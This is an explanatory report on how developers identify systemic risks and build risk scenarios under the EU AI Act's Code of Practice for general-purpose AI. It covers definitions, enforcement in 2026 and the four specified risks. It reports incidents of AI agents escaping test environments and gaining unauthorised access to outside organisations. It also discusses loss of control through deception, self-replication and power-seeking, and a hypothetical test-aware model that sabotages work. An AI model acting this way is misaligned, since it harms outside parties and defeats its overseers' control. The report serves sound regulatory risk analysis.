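# Identifying systemic risks and building risk scenarios under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

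## The law, the Code and the order of steps

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs the Code promises to identify the large-scale harms each of these models could cause and to write scenarios of how each harm could happen. It then tests the model, estimates the risks and decides whether they are acceptable.

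Identification comes first because developers design their tests and safeguards around the risks on their list. A risk missing from that list will probably go untested.

### Which models, and which duties

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in phases. Duties for developers of general-purpose models (the Act calls them "providers") began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. As a working rule, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training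 content.

Article 51 of the Act defines a more strictly regulated class of general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities). A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. Because there is no agreed way to measure high impact directly, the law presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations in total. 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would exceed that threshold in about 29 days.

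Training computation is a weak proxy for what the finished model can do, and the Act allows for error in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

Article 55 then gives the developer of such a model four duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. And it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft. The list of risks, the procedure for finding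 them and the use of scenarios all come from the Code, not from Article 55.

### What a signature is worth

The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared in a process with many stakeholders. The safety chapter names nine of these experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an "adequate" way for developers to demonstrate compliance.

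Under Article 55(2), a developer may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical norm that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under the same paragraph, developers that comply with the standard receive a "presumption of conformity". Some writers wrongly say that following the Code earns this presumption too. Article 56 lets the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but attaches no presumption to that step either. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

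If the Code gave signatories a presumption of conformity, the AI Office would have to rebut it before finding a breach. Because it doesn't, a signatory that has followed every measure has good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may still conclude that it failed to assess a systemic risk properly. The Code does give signatories a known route to demonstrating compliance, which the Commission says involves less paperwork and offers more legal certainty than other routes. A smaller benefit is that, under Article 101, the Commission takes commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

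In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few that train models with systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

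A developer that does not sign the Code still has the duties of Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission seems likely to judge those means against the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the EU, concludes from the AI Office's first letters that the office expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters by another route. This is one practitioner's inference, but a non-signatory with no structured way of identifying risks would have trouble explaining what it did instead.

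Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, so that companies apply the Code consistently. The Scientific Panel, a separate body of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office and national authorities on enforcement and can alert the office to a model that may pose systemic risk. Under the Code, signatories must take account of relevant information from the panel when they compile their list of risks.

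### The four steps and when they run

Measure 1.2 of the chapter combines light, continuous work with a heavier process that a signatory runs at set moments. The light work goes on throughout a model's life, development included. The signatory runs quick evaluations, often automated ones, at trigger points that it has defined beforehand, for instance a certain amount of training computation, a stage of development or a widening of user access. After release it monitors the model in use and takes account of serious incidents. Depending on the results, it looks more closely or starts the full process, which has four steps:

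1. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model, and develop scenarios for each.
2. Analyse each identified risk. This includes gathering outside evidence, evaluating the model, modelling the pathways to harm and estimating the risk.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the signatory has set in advance.
4. If they are not acceptable, add safety or security measures and start again from step 1.

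Step 4 sends the developer back to identification rather than only to a new round of tests. Suppose a model proves good at breaking into computer networks, and the developer adds a second model to monitor it. Retesting may well show that the danger of cyberattacks has fallen, but the system now has a new part whose failures could cause harm in a way that no earlier scenario covered. Returning to step 1 obliges the developer to look for such failures. Samwald and colleagues limit the burden by letting signatories keep any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

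A signatory must complete the full process at least once before placing a model on the market. It must repeat the process when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds, as might happen after a serious incident or a substantial upgrade. The Code also requires updates at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

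A model can exist for months before release, and during that time a signatory may be doing only the lighter checks, unless the results show that more is needed. The incidents that prompted the EU's first enforcement work happened during testing.

The developer records all this in two documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, its standing account of how it manages systemic risk across its models. The Framework contains the trigger points, the criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards planned for each level of risk and who is responsible for what within the company. For risks with defined levels, the developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. A signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market,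 then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It reassesses the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think it is inadequate.

The Model Report covers a single model. In it, the developer tells the AI Office which risks it identified, how it assessed and reduced them, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A regulator can read the Framework to judge whether the developer's method is sensible, but the developer must use the Model Report to show that it applied that method to the model it is about to sell.

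### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year after the duties began, the AI Office could not compel anyone to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office could engage with developers informally until 2 August 2026, when its formal powers took effect. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and order corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

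The office used these powers within the month. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to Monday 24 August, which fits all the evidence except a law firm's note on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, that gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because by 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported, citing Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The error may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, mentioned in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

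More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. A smaller group, some developers of the most advanced models, received questions on safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. None of the press accounts mentions questions about lists of risks or about scenarios, but Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on their Article 55 duties, which include risk assessment.

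A company that refuses to answer a Commission request can be fined, but accounts of the procedure differ. The note on Mondaq lists fines under Article 101 for ignoring a request and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. According to Euractiv, the Commission would fine a company only if it also ignored a second request. Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied, so the question has remained theoretical.

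Two incidents from the summer prompted the requests. In July, agents running on OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays, without having verified it, Euronews' report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

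It is uncertain whether the law covers such cases. Constantin reports that lawyers point to the Act's research exemption, which excludes research, testing and development on models before they go on the market. Article 55, however, imposes a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The courts have not yet ruled on how the two provisions fit together. Signatories to the Code accept that risk assessment continues throughout development. But the AI Office enforces the Act, and if the exemption applies, the Office may have little power to hold signatories to that commitment before a model's release.

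The Commission nevertheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. In DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, Virkkunen said it had asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had corrected their practices. She said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. According to a spokesperson whose remarks Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are much closer to risk identification than the August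 questions described in press accounts.

On 9 November, Virkkunen told ECO that a formal investigation was still only a possible next step, although headlines in October had already referred to an investigation (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). No account up to early December reports a fine or a compulsory model evaluation.

It is unclear how far the office can check the answers it receives. In June 2026, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the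 results of developers' own evaluations.

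## What makes a risk systemic

Every signatory must assess four risks that the Code specifies. Each developer also works out for itself which of its model's other risks are systemic, starting from the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The Code splits the conditions in that definition into lists that a safety team can work through. But a voluntary code cannot change what the Act means, and lawyers disagree about the clause that excludes the most risks.

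### The definition clause by clause

Samwald and colleagues reproduce the definition at the start of the Code's Appendix 1. A risk is systemic only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
3. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on its model to the people who use those products.

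The second condition, an impact on the market, can be met in two ways. The impact may come from the models' reach, roughly the number of people and businesses that use them, or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a developer cannot leave a risk off its list merely because the harm has not happened yet.

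Read literally, the market condition would exclude the risk of a chatbot harming public health by driving thousands of people into depression, unless the risk also had a significant impact on the EU market. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, suggest that the condition may come from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article on harmonising the internal market, and from its roots in product safety law. On a narrow reading, only economic effects would count. They prefer a broader reading, in which a serious threat to fundamental rights is also an impact on the market, because EU law constructs the market and builds those rights into it. They concede that the wording still requires a developer to show some market impact separately, and they want lawmakers to delete the condition. The condition probably excludes little in practice, because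 a harm large enough to meet the other conditions will usually also disrupt work, trade or public spending.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better one. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring these capabilities by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a few underlying scores and identifying which models score highest.

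In a September 2025 draft paper, Hacker and colleagues point out that under a rising standard, GPT-4o could lose its systemic-risk status within months because competitors had released stronger models, even though its users and its dangers had stayed the same. They propose tying the standard to a reference point, such as the Act's enactment in 2024, and raising it only slightly over time. But they acknowledge that the Commission's guidelines reject any fixed level. A developer therefore has to keep comparing its model with the most advanced models as they improve.

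### The Code's three lists

Appendix 1.1 of the Code lists a type of risk for each of the five protected interests, with examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their list of possible risks. For instance, effects on mental health fall under public health, discrimination and loss of privacy under fundamental rights, and damage to democratic processes and concentration of power under society as a whole. A developer must consider each example but may conclude that the risk is not systemic for its model. Appendix 1.1 has no separate type for the market impact that comes from reach, and reach appears only in the two lists that follow.

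Appendix 1.2 describes the nature of systemic risks. Its three "essential" characteristics are the three conditions of Article 3(65). Another six are "contributing":

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only at the frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
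- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A deliberately released pathogen could have all six contributing characteristics if a widely available model helped people make it. The risk from a slight political slant in a popular chatbot would depend heavily on reach, but it would develop slowly and would not require anyone to act maliciously. The Code does not set a minimum number of characteristics or assign them weights, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same borderline risk. Under a recital, signatories in doubt are to interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition.

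Appendix 1.3 lists sources of risk, starting with 14 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, long-horizon planning and the ability to evade human oversight. It also lists ten propensities, or tendencies in how a model behaves, such as discriminatory bias, "hallucination" (stating falsehoods as fact) and resistance to having its goals changed. A further 13 entries cover affordances and context, meaning what the model has access to, how the developer releases it and the surroundings it operates in. Examples are access to tools, weak protection against theft and the number of end-users. Much of this elaborates on Recital 110 of the Act. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the recital as listing misuse, reliability, fairness, security, autonomy and access to tools among the influences on systemic risk.

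The Code defines a risk source as a factor that, "alone or in combination with other factors", might give rise to a risk. One example, which the appendix lists under capabilities, is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. This ability harms no one by itself. But if the model also tends to deceive, and its developer gives it access to company servers with little supervision, it might behave well in tests and sabotage work afterwards. The risk is the resulting loss of control, and the ability, the tendency and the access are its sources. If a developer listed "test awareness" as a risk, it would not have identified a harm whose probability or severity it could estimate.

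The Code lists hallucination in Appendix 1.3 as a source of systemic risk, although Hacker and colleagues cite the entry as evidence that the Code recognises hallucination as a potential systemic risk. The corresponding risk in Appendix 1.1 is false content, and a developer would still have to explain how a model's errors lead to large-scale harm. Discrimination appears in both appendices, as a risk to non-discrimination in Appendix 1.1 and as a biased tendency in Appendix 1.3.

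Separating capabilities from propensities and context also helps avoid assuming that a capable model is dangerous. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model with middling scores on general tests may still have dangerous tendencies. In a preliminary answer on AI agents, the European Commission likewise says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk.

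### "Specific to high-impact capabilities"

Most of the disagreement comes down to the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three meanings.

Under the strictest interpretation, a category of risk is systemic only if it is exclusive to the most advanced models. This would exclude almost every category, even standard examples such as cyberattacks and disinformation, because older models can also give some help with those.

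Under the loosest reading, a risk only has to stem from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have them too. Writing text and generating images would then qualify, so almost any large-scale harm from a chatbot could be systemic.

An intermediate view is that a risk is specific if its level is significantly higher for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In an invented example, a terrorist group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out a particular attack with help from an older model and a 1 in 100 chance with help from a frontier model. If the damage would be the same either way, expected harm is ten times higher with the frontier model, so the risk is specific to it. If both models gave the group a 1 in 10 chance, the risk would be far greater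 but not specific to the frontier model.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the comparison of risk levels prevails. It fits Article 3(2) and also Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capabilities. They cite Article 51 against the loosest meaning, because it ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. They also cite the Commission's guidelines and the Code's list of capabilities. The list is weaker support than they suggest, because it also includes processing several kinds of media and using tools, which many less capable models can do.

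The comparison is the most workable of the three, but it leaves developers considerable discretion because the Act does not define how much higher the risk must be or which weaker models belong in the comparison. As weaker models catch up, a risk can also stop being specific to the frontier while becoming more widespread.

### Can reach make a risk systemic?

Suppose a moderately capable chatbot becomes the default assistant on hundreds of millions of phones, and its answers slightly favour one political side. No single answer matters much, but together the answers might shift public opinion. The harm would come from the number of users, and a more capable model with the same slant and the same users would do no more damage.

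The wording of Article 3(65) seems to exclude harms that arise only from a model's wide use. A risk must meet all three of the article's conditions, and reach appears only in the second, as one way a risk can affect the market. Wide use can therefore satisfy the second condition without satisfying the first, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act supports this reading, since it assumes that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Hacker and colleagues' comparison of risk levels also excludes a widely used chatbot with middling capabilities, although they consider this a defect in the law.

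*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for including reach. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. It cites Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which says that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Recital 111 starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, but it also accepts a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate further models that have capabilities or an "impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The designation criteria in Annex XIII include the number of registered end-users and the model's market impact, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business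 users in the EU have access to the model.

The European Commission has itself written, in a set of questions and answers, that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". (Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps.)

Röttger and colleagues are concerned mainly with bias: political slant, gender and racial stereotypes, a drift towards American cultural norms, and misinformation that millions of people absorb a little at a time. Any reasonably capable language model can have these biases, and they cause harm through ordinary use rather than deliberate misuse. The researchers concede that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they consider harms from reach "almost certainly" under way already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks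 are.

Most of the study's legal evidence concerns which models the Commission may subject to the duties of Article 55, whereas a developer listing risks needs to know which risks of a model already subject to those duties are systemic. The best argument for including reach is that these questions are hard to separate. If the Commission designated a middling model because of its many users, and harms from reach could never be systemic, the developer would have to assess the systemic risks of a model that might have none. However, Annex XIII lists users alongside model size, data and computation, so the Commission could weigh reach as one factor without treating it as sufficient. Recitals help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

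For a model that is subject to Article 55 because of its capabilities, the text better supports excluding harms that come from reach alone. Reach can still supply the market impact, and it can raise the level of risk if people adopt or trust the model because it is more capable than others. For a model that the Commission designated because of its reach, some version of the inclusive reading seems unavoidable. Hacker and colleagues would remove the problem by amending the Act to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and to set separate thresholds to determine which developers must comply.

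Other EU laws put less weight on capability. In finance, the regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Its focus is failure that spreads from one institution to the next, whereas the Code treats chain reactions as only a contributing characteristic. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, has no general definition of systemic risk. Instead, it requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four categories of risk: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, civic discourse and public security; and gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. If the middling chatbot with the political slant were part of such a platform, the DSA would be the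 more natural law to apply. The DSA and the AI Act also overlap. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties unless it poses significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover.

### Hard cases

A harm that weaker models cause equally well fails the comparison, however serious it is. False statements may fail it more clearly, since error rates have tended to decline as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that measured hallucination rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. Both models are old now, and the figures don't measure how much damage each error does. A fluent answer with plausible but misleading sources may persuade more people to act on it. Hacker and colleagues see this as at best a narrow basis for treating hallucination as a systemic risk, and a developer would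 need evidence that users trust a stronger model's errors more.

They are more confident about environmental damage, which they consider systemic because the most advanced models consume disproportionate amounts of energy and water. But consumption depends on how much computation a model needs, and an inefficient model with poor abilities could do the same damage, so it is doubtful that the harm is specific to high-impact capabilities.

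The Code's list of examples includes intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Such images violate fundamental rights, and one model can supply them through many apps. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the platform X under the DSA. Manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child abuse material had appeared on X, and the investigation concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

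AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* argues that Grok's reach through X could be decisive in making it a model with systemic risk. These images fall under Appendix 1.1 of the Code, not Appendix 1.4 as the report says. Every signatory must treat the risks in Appendix 1.4 as identified, but xAI, which signed the safety chapter, only has to consider those in Appendix 1.1 and may conclude that they are not systemic. It would have a case if the risk is compared with that from existing models, since Hacker and colleagues point out that image models far from the frontier already "undress" people in photographs. Grok differed from those models because it was built into a social network. The risk is therefore systemic if reach is enough to make it so. Otherwise it probably is not, unless a model makes such images markedly more convincing or easier to produce than existing tools do. Even if the risk is not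 systemic under the Code, other laws address some of it. These include the DSA and an amendment to the AI Act that, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate such material.

It is unclear whether frontier models pose a greater risk of emotional dependence than weaker chatbots do. Public mental health is on the Code's list, and a companion app can expose many lonely users to the same model's behaviour. But people also grow attached to much simpler chatbots. A frontier model may make dependence more common or more severe because it holds longer conversations and adapts better to each person, or it may only offer a more polished version of what weaker models provide. The definition of systemic risk doesn't settle which is true. That requires data on rates of dependence among similar users of stronger and weaker models. Developers hold much of this usage data, so a developer would struggle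 to justify leaving the risk off its list without having examined it.

Discrimination in hiring has a stronger claim to being a systemic risk. One model can power the recruitment software of hundreds of employers, who may then all reject the same applicants. This is a clear case of harm propagating across the value chain, and it directly affects the labour market because good candidates end up in the wrong jobs or in none. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) includes harmful bias and discrimination among the four categories of systemic risk that it draws from the AI Act.

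The evidence on specificity is mixed. Hacker and colleagues report that training on human or AI feedback can reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because employers and others use advanced models more widely and trust them more. Wider use and greater trust count towards specificity if they result from the models' greater capabilities, but they show only reach if they result solely from a model being bundled with office software. On balance the risk qualifies as systemic, but a developer whose tests showed less bias than in weaker models, including implicit bias, could reasonably argue that it does not. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems cover hiring, but lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027.

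Mass job loss usually falls outside a single developer's list of systemic risks because it is hard to attribute to one model. In other respects it seems to qualify easily: it would have an enormous impact on the market, it would spread through every company that builds on the models, and more capable models can presumably replace more workers. "Economic security" is even among the Code's examples. Röttger and colleagues set labour-market disruption aside as a risk of AI in general, since the Act regulates specific models. The definition in Article 3(65) does refer to models in the plural, so the risk may well fit it. But the Code requires signatories to identify the risks that stem from the particular model they are assessing. If employers could replace the same workers with any of five competing models, withholding one of them would save few jobs. Mass job loss would belong on a developer's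 list if its model were so far ahead that employers had no substitute.

Concentration of power is easier to link to the most capable models. A company or government that wanted to dominate its rivals would gain most from a model that could automate research, find security flaws or persuade people better than competing models. The risk also has several of the contributing characteristics, since a few actors could cause it and it might be very hard to undo. If power accumulates because thousands of businesses come to depend on one developer's model, the risk meets all three conditions and is systemic.

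It is unclear what "propagated at scale across the value chain" would mean if the developer keeps its best model to itself and uses it to gain an advantage, because the harm then need not pass through any downstream company. A signatory should still include this case, because the Code's definition of "use" includes the signatory's own use and its recitals call for a reading that serves the purpose of assessing systemic risk. Under the Act alone, a developer could argue that the third condition is not met.

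## The four risks every signatory must assess

A signatory must list four risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Under point (1) of Measure 2.1, the signatory searches for systemic risks and keeps those it judges to meet the definition. Under point (2), it adds the four "specified" risks of Appendix 1.4 regardless of what it found, so CBRN is on the list even for a model with little ability in chemistry.

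The developer must write scenarios for each specified risk, analyse it and estimate it before dismissing it. After doing so, it may conclude that its model adds almost nothing to the risk. A recital allows methods below the state of the art where they conclusively rule a risk out, so a model that fails simple chemistry tests probably doesn't need a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

### What each risk covers

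Samwald and colleagues describe both CBRN and cyber offence risks as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. Lower barriers allow more people to attack, such as someone with no training in biology who can now follow a laboratory protocol. Greater impact means that people who could already attack do more damage, for instance an expert team that makes a pathogen harder to treat. A developer that tested only whether its model helps novices would miss the risk from experts. Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a signatory can't ignore a plausible route to an attack just because it fits neither description.

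The **CBRN** entry covers "attacks or accidents", from the design of weapons or materials to their release and use. It therefore includes a case where a well-meaning researcher follows a model's bad advice and lets a pathogen escape. It excludes conventional bombs and firearms, but a developer should still consider them as possible risks to public security. A model's help would not count as significant if it were just as easy to get from a textbook.

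**Loss of control.** This is the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The appendix lists possible origins, such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. A criminal who orders a model to attack a bank has not lost control of it, so that case belongs under cyber offence. Ordinary unreliability is harder to classify. An operator can still shut down an agent that deletes the wrong files but stops when told to, but an agent that often ignores instructions is arguably not under reliable direction. The March 2025 draft covered only loss of control that might lead to large-scale threats or to another systemic risk. The final entry has no such condition, so minor failures are excluded only by the Act's general definition of systemic risk.

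**Cyber offence.** This entry covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. Its examples are automated discovery of security flaws, writing code that exploits them, use in live operations and scaling up attacks. A single crude phishing email doesn't qualify, but one criminal using a model to run thousands of tailored attacks at once probably does. Unlike the CBRN entry, this one doesn't mention accidents. If faulty AI-written code took hospital computers offline, that wouldn't be an attack, so the developer would have to treat the danger as a risk to critical infrastructure, which is only an example on the wider list in Appendix 1.1.

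**Harmful manipulation** is the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed at either a large population or people with high-stakes decisions to make. The means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, especially over long conversations and where people can't detect the influence. The word "strategic" seems to exclude a chatbot whose answers lean to one side only because of its training data. The definition also excludes emotional dependence, unless someone exploits it, and a fraud against one pensioner. The same fraud against 100,000 pensioners might be included, but the text doesn't say how many people count as a large population. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* used an earlier version of this entry to show how much the drafters left to developers' own assessment. The March 2025 version was more concrete in some respects. Unlike the final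 text, it named large-scale fraud and referred developers to the Commission's guidelines on the manipulative techniques that the AI Act bans.

### From six risks to four

The chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups published three drafts before the final Code. The first two came out on 14 November and 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024), and the third in March 2025. According to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first draft listed six systemic risks.

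| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Cyber offence | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Manipulation | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Loss of control | Own entry | Own entry, as "loss of human oversight" | Own entry | Own entry |
| Automated AI research | Own entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Possible origin of loss of control |
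| Large-scale discrimination | Own entry | Own entry | On the list of other risks | Example on the wider list |

Automated AI research means using models to develop better models. In *EU AI Act* (12 December 2024), staff of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face objected to treating this as a risk in itself, saying that at best it contributed to other risks. A week later, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs moved it under loss of human oversight. They said they had clarified "that model capabilities are not risks in themselves", though they didn't mention AI research in particular. In the final text, loss of control may emerge from a model "autonomously creating or improving" AI, and the ability to automate AI research is a listed source of risk. Speeding up research while people remain in charge is therefore not by itself a specified risk. If a developer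 used that speed to dominate its rivals, the risk would be concentration of power, which is on the wider list.

Discrimination stayed on the list one draft longer, until March. The December version covered "large-scale, illegal discrimination" that results from a model's tendencies, for example when many employers or authorities use the model in automated decisions. It excluded deliberate misuse. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), gave two reasons for the shorter list. They had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they considered some of the omitted risks serious but better addressed by other parts of the AI Act or by other laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant platforms. Discrimination was the only entry removed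 between those two drafts, so these reasons must apply at least partly to it. The same draft restored the name "loss of control" because commenters had found it clearer.

In December the chairs had also published the considerations behind their selection. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as its speed and whether it could be reversed. The rest were practical, namely that major international frameworks recognise the risk, that developers can assess it, and that earlier work has shown at least part of it can be assessed. The chairs removed the practical considerations in March because they might change and might depend on a signatory's circumstances. The final appendix mentions types, characteristics and sources of risk, along with "international approaches" and Recital 110 of the Act, but doesn't explain how the chairs judged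 each candidate risk.

The AI Office suggested in the December draft that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead. It reasoned that systemic risk is a concept of the Act and must mean the same for every developer, including those that don't sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code, so developers that haven't signed it, such as Meta, have the duties of Article 55 but no fixed list of risks to assess.

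Meanwhile, the requirement to consider the wider list became stronger. The March draft called its entries "other types of risks for potential consideration", and a signatory had to select one only if it could reasonably foresee that the model would pose a systemic risk of that kind. The final Code requires signatories to compile a list of possible risks, drawing on the examples in the wider list. It also adds examples such as public mental health and concentration of power, and replaces the stability of the financial system with "economic security".

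### What changes when a risk is specified

If a developer's own search identifies discrimination as a systemic risk of its model, most of the later work is the same as for CBRN, from writing scenarios to deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the criteria for that decision can differ. For a specified risk, Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined at least by the model's capabilities, including one or more that the model has not reached. Tiers are also the default for other identified risks, but the developer may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. The March draft was less strict and made tiers mandatory only for the selected risks, as the chairs' note quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* shows.

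Discrimination shows why the exception exists. A tier for cyber offence might be that a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software without help. Capability tiers would be a poor guide to discrimination, because a more capable model isn't necessarily more biased. A developer could instead set a maximum gap between the rates at which its model shortlists equally qualified men and women, which would be at least as precise as a tier. But the Code's requirement to be measurable applies only to tiers, so another developer might propose a looser, verbal standard and try to justify it in its Framework.

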